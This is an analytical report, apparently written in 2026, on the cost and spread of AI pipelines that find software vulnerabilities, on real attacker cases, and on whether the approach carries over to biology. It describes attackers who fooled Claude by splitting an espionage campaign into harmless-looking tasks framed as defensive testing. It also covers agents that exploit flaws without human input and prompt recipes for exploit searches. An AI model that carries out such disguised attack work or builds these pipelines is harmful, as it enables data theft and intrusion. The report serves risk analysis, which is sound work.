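Suppose a pipeline costs $9,000 to build, enough to pay two specialists $1,500 a day each for three days, and each finding costs $20 in model use. Including the cost of building, the average cost per finding is $920 for ten findings and $50 for 300. The last column of the table adds the cost of a person spending 45 minutes checking each finding, at an assumed $60 an hour.

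| Number of findings | Cost of each, without checking | Cost of each, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,020 | $9,065 |
| 10 | $920 | $965 |
| 300 | $50 | $95 |

A pipeline therefore suits people with many targets. A criminal group that can make money from any vulnerable website can spread the cost of building one over hundreds of flaws. Someone with a grudge against a single company can't, and would do better to hire an expert for a week or use a general agent, which costs almost nothing to set up.

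The running cost has two parts:

v = c/p + (1 + k)h

Here c is the price of one attempt, p is the chance that an attempt finds a real flaw, k is the number of false reports per real one, and h is the cost of checking a report. Published prices usually include only c/p.

### What researchers have paid

An early example shows how much the second part can matter. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Sean Heelan (2025), an experienced vulnerability researcher, describes searching ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He used OpenAI's o3 model with no tools and no scaffold beyond a script that repeated the same request. He first tested the model on a flaw he had already found by hand. Given the relevant 3,300 lines of code, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs. When he supplied about 12,000 lines for another 100 runs, o3 found the known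 flaw only once, but one of its other reports described a similar flaw that was new to him.

IBM puts the cost of the hundred runs at about $116. Heelan estimated that there were about 50 useless reports for every useful one. If each report took 15 minutes to read, reading all 51 at the same $60 an hour would cost about $765, more than six times the cost of the runs.

Heelan had also decided which part of the kernel to search and which code the model needed to see. He told the model to look for one type of flaw, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and he knew enough to recognise a new example among mostly wrong reports. He concluded that models of that generation would make experts much more efficient but would not replace them.

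Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a later experiment in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 working exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. No one had to read the output to judge whether an exploit worked, because an automatic check did so, for instance by waiting for a network connection that QuickJS could not normally make. A run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. For the hardest task, the successful run cost about $50, or closer to $150 counting the other agents working on it at the same time.

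Heelan expects that attackers will soon be limited by the amount of model output they can buy, not the number of hackers they employ. His evidence is good for tasks where an agent can search in private and check its own answers. He acknowledges that it is weaker for browsers, whose JavaScript engines are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS, and for work inside a live network, where one mistake can get the attacker thrown out.

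According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, researchers at the security firms TrendAI and CHT Security built a purpose-built pipeline in three days to search WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites that run WordPress. A model read the code for possible flaws, other software automatically set up a test copy of the website, and the pipeline then tried each suspected flaw in a real browser. In 72 hours of scanning, it found more than 300 critical zero-days at an average cost of about $20 each.

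The browser test removed more than 80% of the false reports, but the researchers still spent 30 to 60 minutes checking each finding by hand. At that rate, 300 findings take one person 150 to 300 hours, or four to eight weeks of full-time work, after three days of scanning. An attacker could skip most of this checking by looking only at flaws in the most widely used plugins.

The figure of $20 per flaw is uncertain. At that price, 300 flaws would cost $6,000. The team recorded about 222 million tokens, which works out to $27 per million, while Heelan paid about $1 per million with Opus 4.5. Either the $20 includes other costs, or the token count covers only part of the search.

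### Does hardened code cost more?

Steven Yu, one of the researchers, warned that the price depends heavily on the quality of the code. WordPress has more than a million plugins, many written by volunteers with no budget for security. If flaws are ten times as rare in better code, p is a tenth as large, and the price rises from $20 to $200. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD is consistent with this, at several hundred dollars per finding. Buttercup's cost in the DARPA final is too, at about $1,400 per flaw, although that figure included repairs.

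One exception is an attack on WordPress's core, which is reviewed far more carefully than most plugins. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) reports that the complete attack cost $25 to develop. (RCE stands for remote code execution, or running one's own code on somebody else's machine.) Adam Kues, a researcher at the company, gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the source code, and in about ten hours the model found two flaws and combined them into an attack that works on a standard installation without a password.

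Kues wrote instructions in a prompt instead of building a pipeline in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* explains that he adapted a prompt OpenAI had used on a mathematics problem, and removed the code's version history so that the model could not look up earlier repairs. He told the model to run up to four agents for at least six hours. The Chinese security site Secrss lists further instructions: assume a typical website, pursue several different lines of attack at once, have opposing agents challenge each flaw, and start again in a new direction after a failure. Cloudflare's engineers had coded some of these measures into their harness, but Kues only had to write them down, so his setup took perhaps a few hours of an expert's time.

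This weakens Yu's warning but doesn't refute it. The $25 is half of one week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription, and the same work might cost more at ordinary commercial rates. It also covers only one successful attempt, and nobody has counted how many similar attempts on well-reviewed software found nothing. But even if only one attempt in 100 succeeded, each success would cost $2,500, a small fraction of the $500,000 that brokers reportedly pay for such an attack.

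### The expertise behind a three-day build

Yu's background casts doubt on his claim to Help Net Security that "any motivated attacker with a credit card can execute this". Wordfence's *Chiao-Lin Yu (Steven Meow)* profiles a researcher at Trend Micro, TrendAI's parent brand, who is probably the same person. He is paid to attack clients' systems with their consent, holds several advanced qualifications and has disclosed more than 30 flaws in major products. Trend Micro had also been running another AI system for finding flaws since mid-2025, and that system had found 21 critical ones. The pipeline took three days for people who already knew what to build, and a beginner would also need time to learn that.

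The code for the systems from DARPA's challenge is public, but outsiders could not easily avoid that cost by reusing it. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that more than half a year later the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". They depended on a cloud environment that DARPA had shut down, where Atlantis, the winner, had needed more than 20 machines. It was also hard to take a good component from one system and use it in another. However, four of the seven teams had published a standalone version or instructions for running their system locally.

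Chin and colleagues then built a common framework and moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding subsystems onto it. The simplest took about one person-day to move, the next about three and the hardest over four, and the central methods stayed the same. On a single machine, with up to 24 hours and $50 of model use for each search, the ported system found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 open-source projects, including three high-severity ones. When Chin and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fixed three of the 10, confirmed one and not yet responded to the other six.

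So the obstacle was real but mostly ordinary engineering, and a few people removed it in days once they had the framework. Most of them worked at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Atlantis, so someone new to the code would probably have needed longer. The framework is now public and accepts more than 1,000 open-source projects without special preparation, so the next user has much less setup work, but still gets crashes rather than finished attacks.

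### What skill adds in practice

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, has better evidence about ordinary wrongdoers. Its analysts collected prompt logs and other files that people had left on machines where they used AI models, and judged how skilled each person was. They concluded that skill largely determines how much a person gets out of AI. Unskilled people produced tools that worked, though not well, and that they could not improve, while the most skilled built pipelines for finding zero-days and platforms for breaking into networks.

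One novice wanted software for flooding websites with traffic and got a basic version from the model. He understood little of the code, so he had to ask the model to fix every fault, and it became less likely to help. Another novice, hunting for bugs to claim rewards, asked for critical flaws of every kind at once and told the model to "be creative", with no idea where it should look.

The most informative case is that of a man who ran a bulk email operation. Talos rated him intermediate to advanced at email and novice to intermediate at programming. The model made up for much of the skill he lacked by doing nearly all the programming, often on instructions as short as "u do it". He knew the business well enough to supply parts of the design and to notice that a report of 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered was implausible. But he couldn't always get faults fixed. The signatures that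 prove where an email comes from failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began to limit his messages.

Talos judged people's skill largely from the same logs that showed their results, so people with poor results were likely to look unskilled. The analysts also saw only people who had left their logs exposed, and careful attackers may differ. A trial that measured skill first and then gave everyone the same model would provide stronger evidence.

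The head of an IBM team that simulates attacks for clients makes a similar distinction, writing that anyone with a budget for model use "and the skill to interpret what comes back" can now find flaws, but that experienced operators still have an advantage in the work after a break-in. AISI's tests give some reason to doubt the second claim, because agents crossed whole simulated networks by themselves, although no security team was trying to stop them.

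### Signs that the barrier is falling

AI can also write the pipeline. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth in DARPA's final, is the best-documented case. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu et al., 2025) reports that the team generated more than 90% of the system's code "with LLM assistance". The team still did the design. It chose the 23 separate strategies for triggering and repairing flaws, decided how to divide the work among about 100 machines, and built much of the system around lessons from three practice rounds.

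But the team later found it significantly harder to debug code that they had not written themselves. FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day of the final, and the team never learned why, because the logs were lost with the rented machines. A missing parameter in one function also silently disabled the checks on many repairs. Sheng and colleagues do not blame AI-written code for either failure, and people make such mistakes too. The case shows that AI had already reduced the work of programming by 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now, but it is poor evidence that a team without expertise could have built the system.

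Free packages reduce the need for design as well. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* describes a set of agents and tools that the Dutch security firm Hadrian modelled on how its own researchers work and released for anyone to use. The set runs inside a general coding agent. Some agents first map the places where an attacker could reach a program, and another turns these into specific scenarios. Agents with instructions for 12 families of flaw then try to prove or reject each scenario, and a separate agent decides which results count as findings.

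Hadrian's chief executive says OpenHack proves that security teams "don't need Mythos" to find critical flaws. He offers no error rate or comparison to support this, and he has a product to promote. OpenHack also relies on its user to approve every move from one phase to the next, and a novice who approves everything gets little benefit from the approvals. It reduces the expertise needed to organise a search much more than the expertise needed to judge whether the search is going well.

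Software can take over some of that judging too. Intruder, another security company, reports that its scanning framework, running without human involvement on models older than Mythos Preview, found and exploited a flaw in a plugin with more than 300,000 users. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) describes an AI-assisted tool that sorts reports of WordPress flaws, both from people and from the company's discovery system, which had found 202 flaws. Both companies sell security products, but if their claims hold up, h in the formula is falling along with c.

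The security researcher Thomas Ptacek went further, predicting in the spring of 2026 that much serious vulnerability research would soon consist of pointing an agent at source code and typing "find me zero days" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*). The attack on WordPress's core came close to this a few months later. But Kues's instructions were longer and better than Ptacek's one-line prompt, and nobody has published a comparison showing what the model would have found without them.

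### Who gains most?

States already employ people who can find flaws and write exploits, so a pipeline mainly lets them do more of both. They can also afford the high running costs of searching well-defended software, and they have operators for the work that follows a break-in.

Lone experts gain more in proportion to what they had before. They already know what to look for and can recognise it, but they lacked the labour of a team. Heelan and Kues each worked at this scale, with model costs that many individuals could afford. An expert who wants to steal or extort still needs a way to turn a flaw into money. Organised criminals already have one, and they can spread the fixed cost over long lists of possible victims. A criminal group with one or two capable members therefore probably gains the most new ability to do harm. IBM similarly argues that second-rank attackers can now do things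 that once required the resources of a state.

Novices gain the least from building pipelines themselves, so for now they benefit most from using what others have built. General agents are narrowing the gap between novices and experts, as Anthropic engineers without security training found, but those engineers used a model that most people could not get.

One skilled builder can equip many such people, and the easiest thing to pass on is a finished exploit. WordPress released its fix for the core flaws on 17 July 2026. Searchlight Cyber held back its method over the weekend, but two other companies independently worked out the full attack, and other researchers then published working code. Ullrich (2026), in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, reported on 20 July that attacks had started shortly after the announcement. People who used the published code did not have to find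 a flaw, design a search or pay for a model. WordPress limited the damage by forcing its fix onto affected websites, which many software makers cannot do.

A pipeline is harder to hand over, as the released DARPA systems show, because it stops working when its environment changes and its users may not be able to fix it. A builder can avoid this problem by keeping the pipeline and selling its results. If building it costs the assumed $9,000, 300 customers could cover that by paying $30 each, on top of the cost of their own searches. Talos expects private toolkits for running whole attacks to spread, partly because AI agents can improve them by studying their own logs.

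Selling widely is also risky for the builder, because every customer who uses a zero-day makes it more likely that a defender will notice the attack and the maintainers will fix the flaw. A builder with one very valuable exploit therefore has reason to sell it to a few rich buyers, while one whose pipeline finds hundreds of flaws cheaply can tolerate losing some and sell to almost anyone.

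## Have attackers built such pipelines?

Attackers have built such pipelines, and investigators had publicly described several by November 2026. In the first well-documented case, from September 2025, people planned an espionage campaign and a model carried out most of it. Later attackers used a model to help build the pipeline or downloaded a finished one. Most of the known harm is stolen data and passwords, and the attackers usually got in through already known weaknesses.

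### A campaign that people designed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Its operators chose the targets and built a framework that connected Claude Code to ordinary penetration-testing tools. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests.

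Claude explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and sorted the stolen data. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking into it. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

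The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much of the skill it supplied. An operator who spends a day designing a framework may do little of the work but supply most of the plan. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its output, just as lawful researchers do.

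Dividing the work helped hide its purpose from the model, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. Anthropic's investigators still noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and shut it down.

### One exploit and one six-hour operation

Three months after Anthropic's disclosure, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Google unit that tracks attackers, found that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agentic tools. The May edition reported the first zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor login, the extra check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. Several criminal groups planned to use it on many victims at once. No harm is known, and Google may have prevented the attack by alerting the tool's makers.

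Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit itself. The code had the textbook layout and long explanations typical of model output, and it included an apparently made-up severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the script. Google had high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, partly because the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which models can detect and fuzzers usually miss. But nobody outside the group knows whether the exploit came from a pipeline or from an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. The exploit also worked only if the attacker already had a valid password.

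The same edition has clearer signs of pipelines. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them, far more than people could easily manage by hand. Other attackers experimented with an add-on that supplies a coding model with lessons from more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities. The add-on let them download the kind of domain knowledge that Cloudflare's engineers put into their prompts.

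*Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attack from Google's third-quarter report. An attacker who probably wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base. The attacker then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning, repaired faults as they arose, and obtained thousands of login details belonging to other organisations.

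The human design was in the instructions, which CyberInsider reports were text files that served as playbooks for the agents. It also reports that Google found the techniques familiar but the speed and independence new. Six hours is much less than the three days in the earlier example, though it may not include the time somebody spent writing the playbooks. If the attacker had copied them from elsewhere, building the system would have taken even less work.

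An espionage group linked to China used Google's Gemini model to design a framework that would observe a target and choose its own actions, but the group did not get beyond trying to build it. In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline on real targets.

### Two hundred companies' data in 34 hours

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the attacks it describes, the model coordinated the work instead of just giving advice. According to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*, agents usually explored, broke in and took the data, while people set the targets and reviewed the results.

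The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* reports that attackers broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. That is an average of about ten minutes per customer. A team working by hand might have taken only the most valuable data. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, notes that cheaper labour makes smaller victims worth attacking.

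Another attacker relied less on the model but stole data from thousands of a similar company's customers. The attacker used the model to learn how the company's systems worked and to help write tools for copying data in bulk. This theft reached more victims than the more automated one, probably because one well-connected provider held so much data. The amount of work a model does by itself is therefore a poor guide to how much harm follows.

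Anthropic warns that these are its most notable cases and are not typical of misuse. They involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so attackers did not need a Mythos-class model to do this much damage.

### From a published repair to a break-in

In the edition of 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". The main evidence was a framework called exploit_agent, which investigators found on a server that its operator had left exposed. As Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* describes it, the framework runs several agents and can use both commercial models and models on the operator's own machines. It works in four steps:

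1. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after the makers announce a repair.
2. It looks for the flaw that the repair removed.
3. It writes an exploit for that flaw.
4. It runs the exploit against websites that may still have the old code.

No person takes part in these steps, and Google had not seen attackers automate the whole sequence before. This is the purest purpose-built pipeline among the recorded cases, because its steps run in a fixed order and serve one kind of task.

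The task suits a pipeline very well because a published repair shows an attacker which function to read, and in AISLE's first test even small models recognised a flaw when given the right function. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports a similar explanation from Google. For a repaired flaw, a model can concentrate on a limited set of sources, such as release notes and the two versions of the code, whereas a search for zero-days has to cover much more. The maintainers, or whoever reported the flaw to them, had already done the hardest part of the discovery. The pipeline depends on victims being slow to install the repair.

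A person still had to set up the framework and give it access to models. One Russian comment in its configuration file labels the access keys as for an exploit_agent "pilot", so this may have been an early trial. Another is an instruction to enter the keys "here, not in the chat". A programmer would have little reason to write that, so a chatbot may have written the file for its user. If so, a model also did some of the designer's work.

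It is harder to establish what harm exploit_agent did than how it worked. The server held data stolen from victims, and records suggest the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held conventional tools for guessing passwords and keeping control of websites, so the stolen data does not show how many break-ins exploit_agent achieved. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google's analyst Kelli Vanderlee says the attackers used models to gain unauthorised access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, describes the system more cautiously as "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in".

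In August, attackers used AI models to test known flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, and to compile lists of targets. They then attacked hundreds of organisations that used the program.

### ARTEX, a design that anyone could borrow

Other attackers used existing open-source penetration-testing frameworks rather than designing their own. The most popular was ARTEX, which a developer calling himself Autumn-27 released in July 2026. It has no model of its own but works with almost any model the user connects. Six specialised agents turn the user's goal into commands, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX*. ARTEX falls between a pipeline and a general agent because its developer fixed the kind of task and the agents' roles, but the models choose many of the individual steps.

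On 13 November, the FBI warned that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against targets including banks, government bodies, hospitals and energy companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI thinks the tool lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and lets small groups run several campaigns at once. Cisco Talos found that skill still helps, though. Most of the attackers' installations used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which did not visibly resist when a user described the job as penetration testing.

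iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the main known cases.

| Attacker | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | over 2,250 customers of ConnectWise, an IT company | at least 162 break-ins |
| A gang in South Korea | over 90 organisations | about 8.2 million stolen records |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | three South Korean banks | exposed data on about 67,000 people |
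| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | over 200 organisations in 14 countries | at least nine break-ins |

The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* points out that Microsoft, which investigated the attack, wrote that Storm-0940 had tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers. Some accounts of the FBI's warning say instead that the attack gave access to that many. The security company Huntress counted the 162 break-ins. Microsoft added that a successful sign-in does not prove that the attacker took any data. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* mentions about 140 breached targets in 11 days. That is so much higher than the count of nine that the two probably use different definitions of a breach.

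In the ConnectWise case, Storm-0940 gained control of a backup application that many companies had given access to their systems. It then used ARTEX to try that access on one customer after another, at up to 2,900 attempts a minute. An ordinary script could have matched that rate, so the speed is not evidence of uplift. The agents contributed more after they got in, when they explored the customers' systems and changed settings so the attackers could return.

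Investigators' records from real networks show that this work was uneven. @IT reports that in a campaign overlapping with Storm-0940's, the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to the deeper parts of a network, and once took only 15 minutes. But in another attack, agents working on the same goal seem to have overwritten each other's changes. Other attempts failed because the stolen account lacked the permissions needed or protective software blocked them. Most of Storm-0940's attempts also failed.

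Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, saying that it was only for authorised tests and that he had no part in the attacks. By then, others had copied it, and a commercial version was available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, though some may belong to lawful testers. If Autumn-27 is telling the truth, ARTEX is a real case of attackers using a tool whose builder meant no harm.

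Google linked a similar tool, CAIRN, to attacks on the American aerospace industry. It also found that an attacker had used another, based on PentAGI, to scan organisations in Asia from late August to early October. Scanning is only preparation for a break-in, and NTN24's account of the PentAGI case doesn't mention any break-ins.

### What "no human in the loop" covers

Google's phrase "without a human in the loop" describes exploit_agent's work from finding the flaw to running the exploit. It does not cover building the framework, choosing what kind of victim to look for, or using what the attack obtains. Google does not think fully autonomous attacks have arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated ones within three to six months. Google sees many attacks, but nobody can check its forecast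 yet.

The remaining human work does little to reduce concern about misuse, because the argument that pipelines can be misused without general agents allows for a human designer. Automating the repetitive stages lets one person run more attacks, even if someone has to supervise everything else.

The limits on what the frameworks can attack matter more. Google found that they exploit simple flaws ("low-complexity vulnerabilities") and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. John Hultquist, the company's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly pursue known, unfixed problems, much faster and on a much larger scale. An organisation that installs security updates promptly, protects its passwords and watches its network should therefore be much harder to attack this way. Easy detection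 helps less when an attacker needs only 15 minutes, because defenders may not see the alert until after the theft.

Like the incident database mentioned earlier, these reports can miss careful attackers. Investigators learned about exploit_agent because somebody left a server open, and ARTEX is easy to spot because its many copies behave alike. The known cases are so far better evidence of what ordinary attackers do than of what the best ones can do.

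Many exploits that models write do not work. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits then appeared online, and security teams had to examine them even though they did nothing. This shows how unreliable models are when nobody tests their output, but it is weak evidence about pipelines that test every exploit automatically.

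### Who benefits from the reports?

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Google's announcement of its November report also promoted its product AI Threat Defense (ETV Bharat, *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks*, 2026). Microsoft, Huntress and CrowdStrike sell security too. Anthropic is a little different because it admits in its reports that criminals used its product, but the reports also advertise how capable that product is.

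The FBI has no product to sell, but its warning relies partly on data from companies that do. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* notes that the claim about attackers gaining high-level access in under three hours comes from Microsoft's data, and that the FBI did not say how many organisations attackers had broken into in total. The count of 1,600 control panels reportedly came from Censys, another security company. A figure given by both the FBI and Microsoft should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

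Some facts are harder to explain as marketing. ConnectWise acknowledged the attack, although this was bad for its business, and had to restore its backup service in stages. South Korean police arrested seven people over the gang's thefts. So the companies' interest is a better reason to doubt their adjectives and forecasts than to doubt that the attacks took place.

### Did AI cause the rise in zero-days?

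Google also published figures on attacks in general. The number of disclosed flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits reached 22 in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. The figures do not show that attackers' pipelines caused these increases.

The comparison is between one unusual month and a yearly average. According to NTN24, the average for 2026 before August was 11 zero-day exploits a month, only 3 more than in 2025, even though models had improved a great deal. Luck is harder to rule out because zero-day exploits do not appear independently. One group may use several in the same campaign, and one investigation may uncover a whole batch. If they did appear independently, at an average rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would have a probability of about 0.2%.

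A genuine rise could also have causes other than attackers' use of AI. Investigators may have become better at noticing zero-days, which would raise the count even if attacks did not increase. Defenders are also using models to search their own code, which probably explains part of the rise in disclosed flaws. The totals do not separate exploits that a model helped to write from those that people wrote alone.

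These cases do not explain the rise in zero-days well. exploit_agent works on flaws that have already been patched, and ARTEX mostly combines stolen passwords with known weaknesses. If such tools were causing the rise, attacks on patched flaws should have increased most. Among the cases from Google's reports described above, only the exploit from May was clearly a zero-day. To show that AI was responsible, investigators would have to look for signs of it in each exploit, as Google did in May, and check whether zero-days had increased most in the kinds of software that models are good at searching for flaws.

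### How much harm?

For theft of data and passwords, the cases meet all three requirements of the argument about misuse: a feasible task, a willing or borrowed designer, and an affordable price. Google considers the cost of good models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers, but some attackers steal access to them. Help Net Security reports that thieves who broke into companies' cloud accounts sometimes ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and $1 million in total in the worst cases. Amazon found a campaign in which attackers used stolen access keys to pay for the model that searched for more keys. In such attacks, the victims cover most of the running cost in the earlier formula.

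The cases do not measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the same organisations the attackers would have broken into with conventional tools. Storm-0940, for example, had been stealing data since 2021 without ARTEX. The best indication of uplift is the amount of work per attacker. It is hard to see how a few people could have sorted through 200 companies' systems by hand in 34 hours, so the gain in speed and scale is probably large. There is much less evidence that attackers reached targets previously beyond their skill.

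The argument therefore holds for espionage, fraud, and the theft of millions of people's records, which are serious but familiar harms. None of these cases involved a long power grid failure, hospital deaths, or destruction on a national scale, although ARTEX users did target energy and healthcare organisations. Quiet espionage may go unnoticed for years, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that it is rare. A pipeline that shut down a country's hospitals would be much harder to miss, so the lack of any reported case is better evidence that no attacker had managed it by November 2026.

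## Does the same route work outside software, for instance in biology?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from software security, which suits pipelines unusually well. In biology and chemistry, people can already use pipelines to design things on a computer, but someone still has to make and test them, and there is only thin evidence that AI helps much with that.

### Why software flaws suit a pipeline

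Four conditions make the search for vulnerabilities easy to hand over to a pipeline:

1. The check is fast, cheap and nearly certain. A program that crashes on a given input will usually crash on it again, and a machine can notice this in seconds.
2. Failed tries cost little. An attacker with a private copy of the software loses only some computing time.
3. The work is digital, so a model can do it through a scaffold without anyone handling materials or equipment.
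4. An attacker can reuse one success. An exploit for a popular program works on every similar copy that its owner has not repaired.

CSIS attributes AI's rapid progress in cyberattacks partly to the digital setting and partly to AI development rewarding skills that are easy to validate. An automatic check therefore helps developers train the model and later helps the pipeline identify which attempts succeeded.

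Even software meets the conditions only in part. In the WordPress plugin search, for example, people still had to check the findings by hand.

The check matters so much because a pipeline makes up for a model's mistakes by trying again. If each try takes time t and succeeds with probability p, the average time to a first success, with one try after another, is

t/p

Suppose that p, the chance that a try succeeds, is 1%. If a try takes ten minutes, success takes about 17 hours on average, or under half an hour with fifty machines sharing the work. If a try is a laboratory experiment that takes two weeks, success takes nearly four years. Making more tries is then a poor remedy, but choosing experiments well enough to raise p to 20% would cut the average to ten weeks.

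### A drug-discovery pipeline in reverse

The best-known demonstration in chemistry is older than today's chatbots. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how the organisers of an arms control conference invited a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to discuss how its technology could be misused. To prepare, Urbina and colleagues changed software that penalised toxic molecules so that it rewarded them instead. Within hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic.

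This was a purpose-built pipeline with no general agent. Someone applying the discount would rightly credit most of the result to the chemists who had built the software for medical work. But those chemists needed only one change to turn it towards harm, as the argument about misuse predicts.

Nobody made any of the molecules, so their toxicity was only predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, not that the molecules were toxic. The software could score nearly two molecules a second because it only estimated their effects, whereas a crash is an observed effect of an input on a program. A search through thousands of candidates also tends to pick out some that score well only because the estimate is wrong. The known nerve agent among the results suggests that the estimates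 had some value, but only experiments could show how much.

### From the computer to the laboratory

The table applies the four conditions to the two halves of such a project.

| Condition | Finding software flaws | Designing on a computer | Making and testing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, nearly certain check | yes, for flaws that cause crashes | fast, but often only a prediction | usually slow |
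| Cheap failures | yes, on a private copy | yes | no, they use up time and materials |
| Digital work | yes | yes | mostly no |
| Reusable success | yes | yes, anyone can copy a design | partly, since each batch needs making |

The entry for reuse is the least reassuring in the last column, because a contagious disease could spread without anyone making more of it. For the worst biological harms, one success might therefore be enough.

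In lawful research too, AI models can generate designs, but testing them takes laboratory work. CSIS describes a project from August 2026 in which researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, of which 16, a little over 5%, worked. A software pipeline could have tried thousands of program inputs overnight, but these researchers had to choose which genomes to make and test them in the laboratory to learn which worked. The project is good evidence that experts can build pipelines for biological design, but it also needed specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening.

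Other kinds of misuse vary in how closely they resemble software security. Phishing is similar because the work is digital, attackers lose little when a message fails, and they can quickly test a stolen password. Propaganda is easy to write, but its author may never learn whether it changed anyone's mind. Nuclear weapons are the least similar. CSIS cites an argument that AI may help states that already have the necessary scientists and industry, a much smaller group than people with access to a model.

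### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The best evidence about the physical stage is the 153-participant trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus.

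Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped novices finish the sequence.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, though, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

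They later combined the results from all five tasks, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made no difference or even slightly lowered the chance of success, but it probably did not triple it. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and they succeeded about six days sooner at keeping cells alive and growing.

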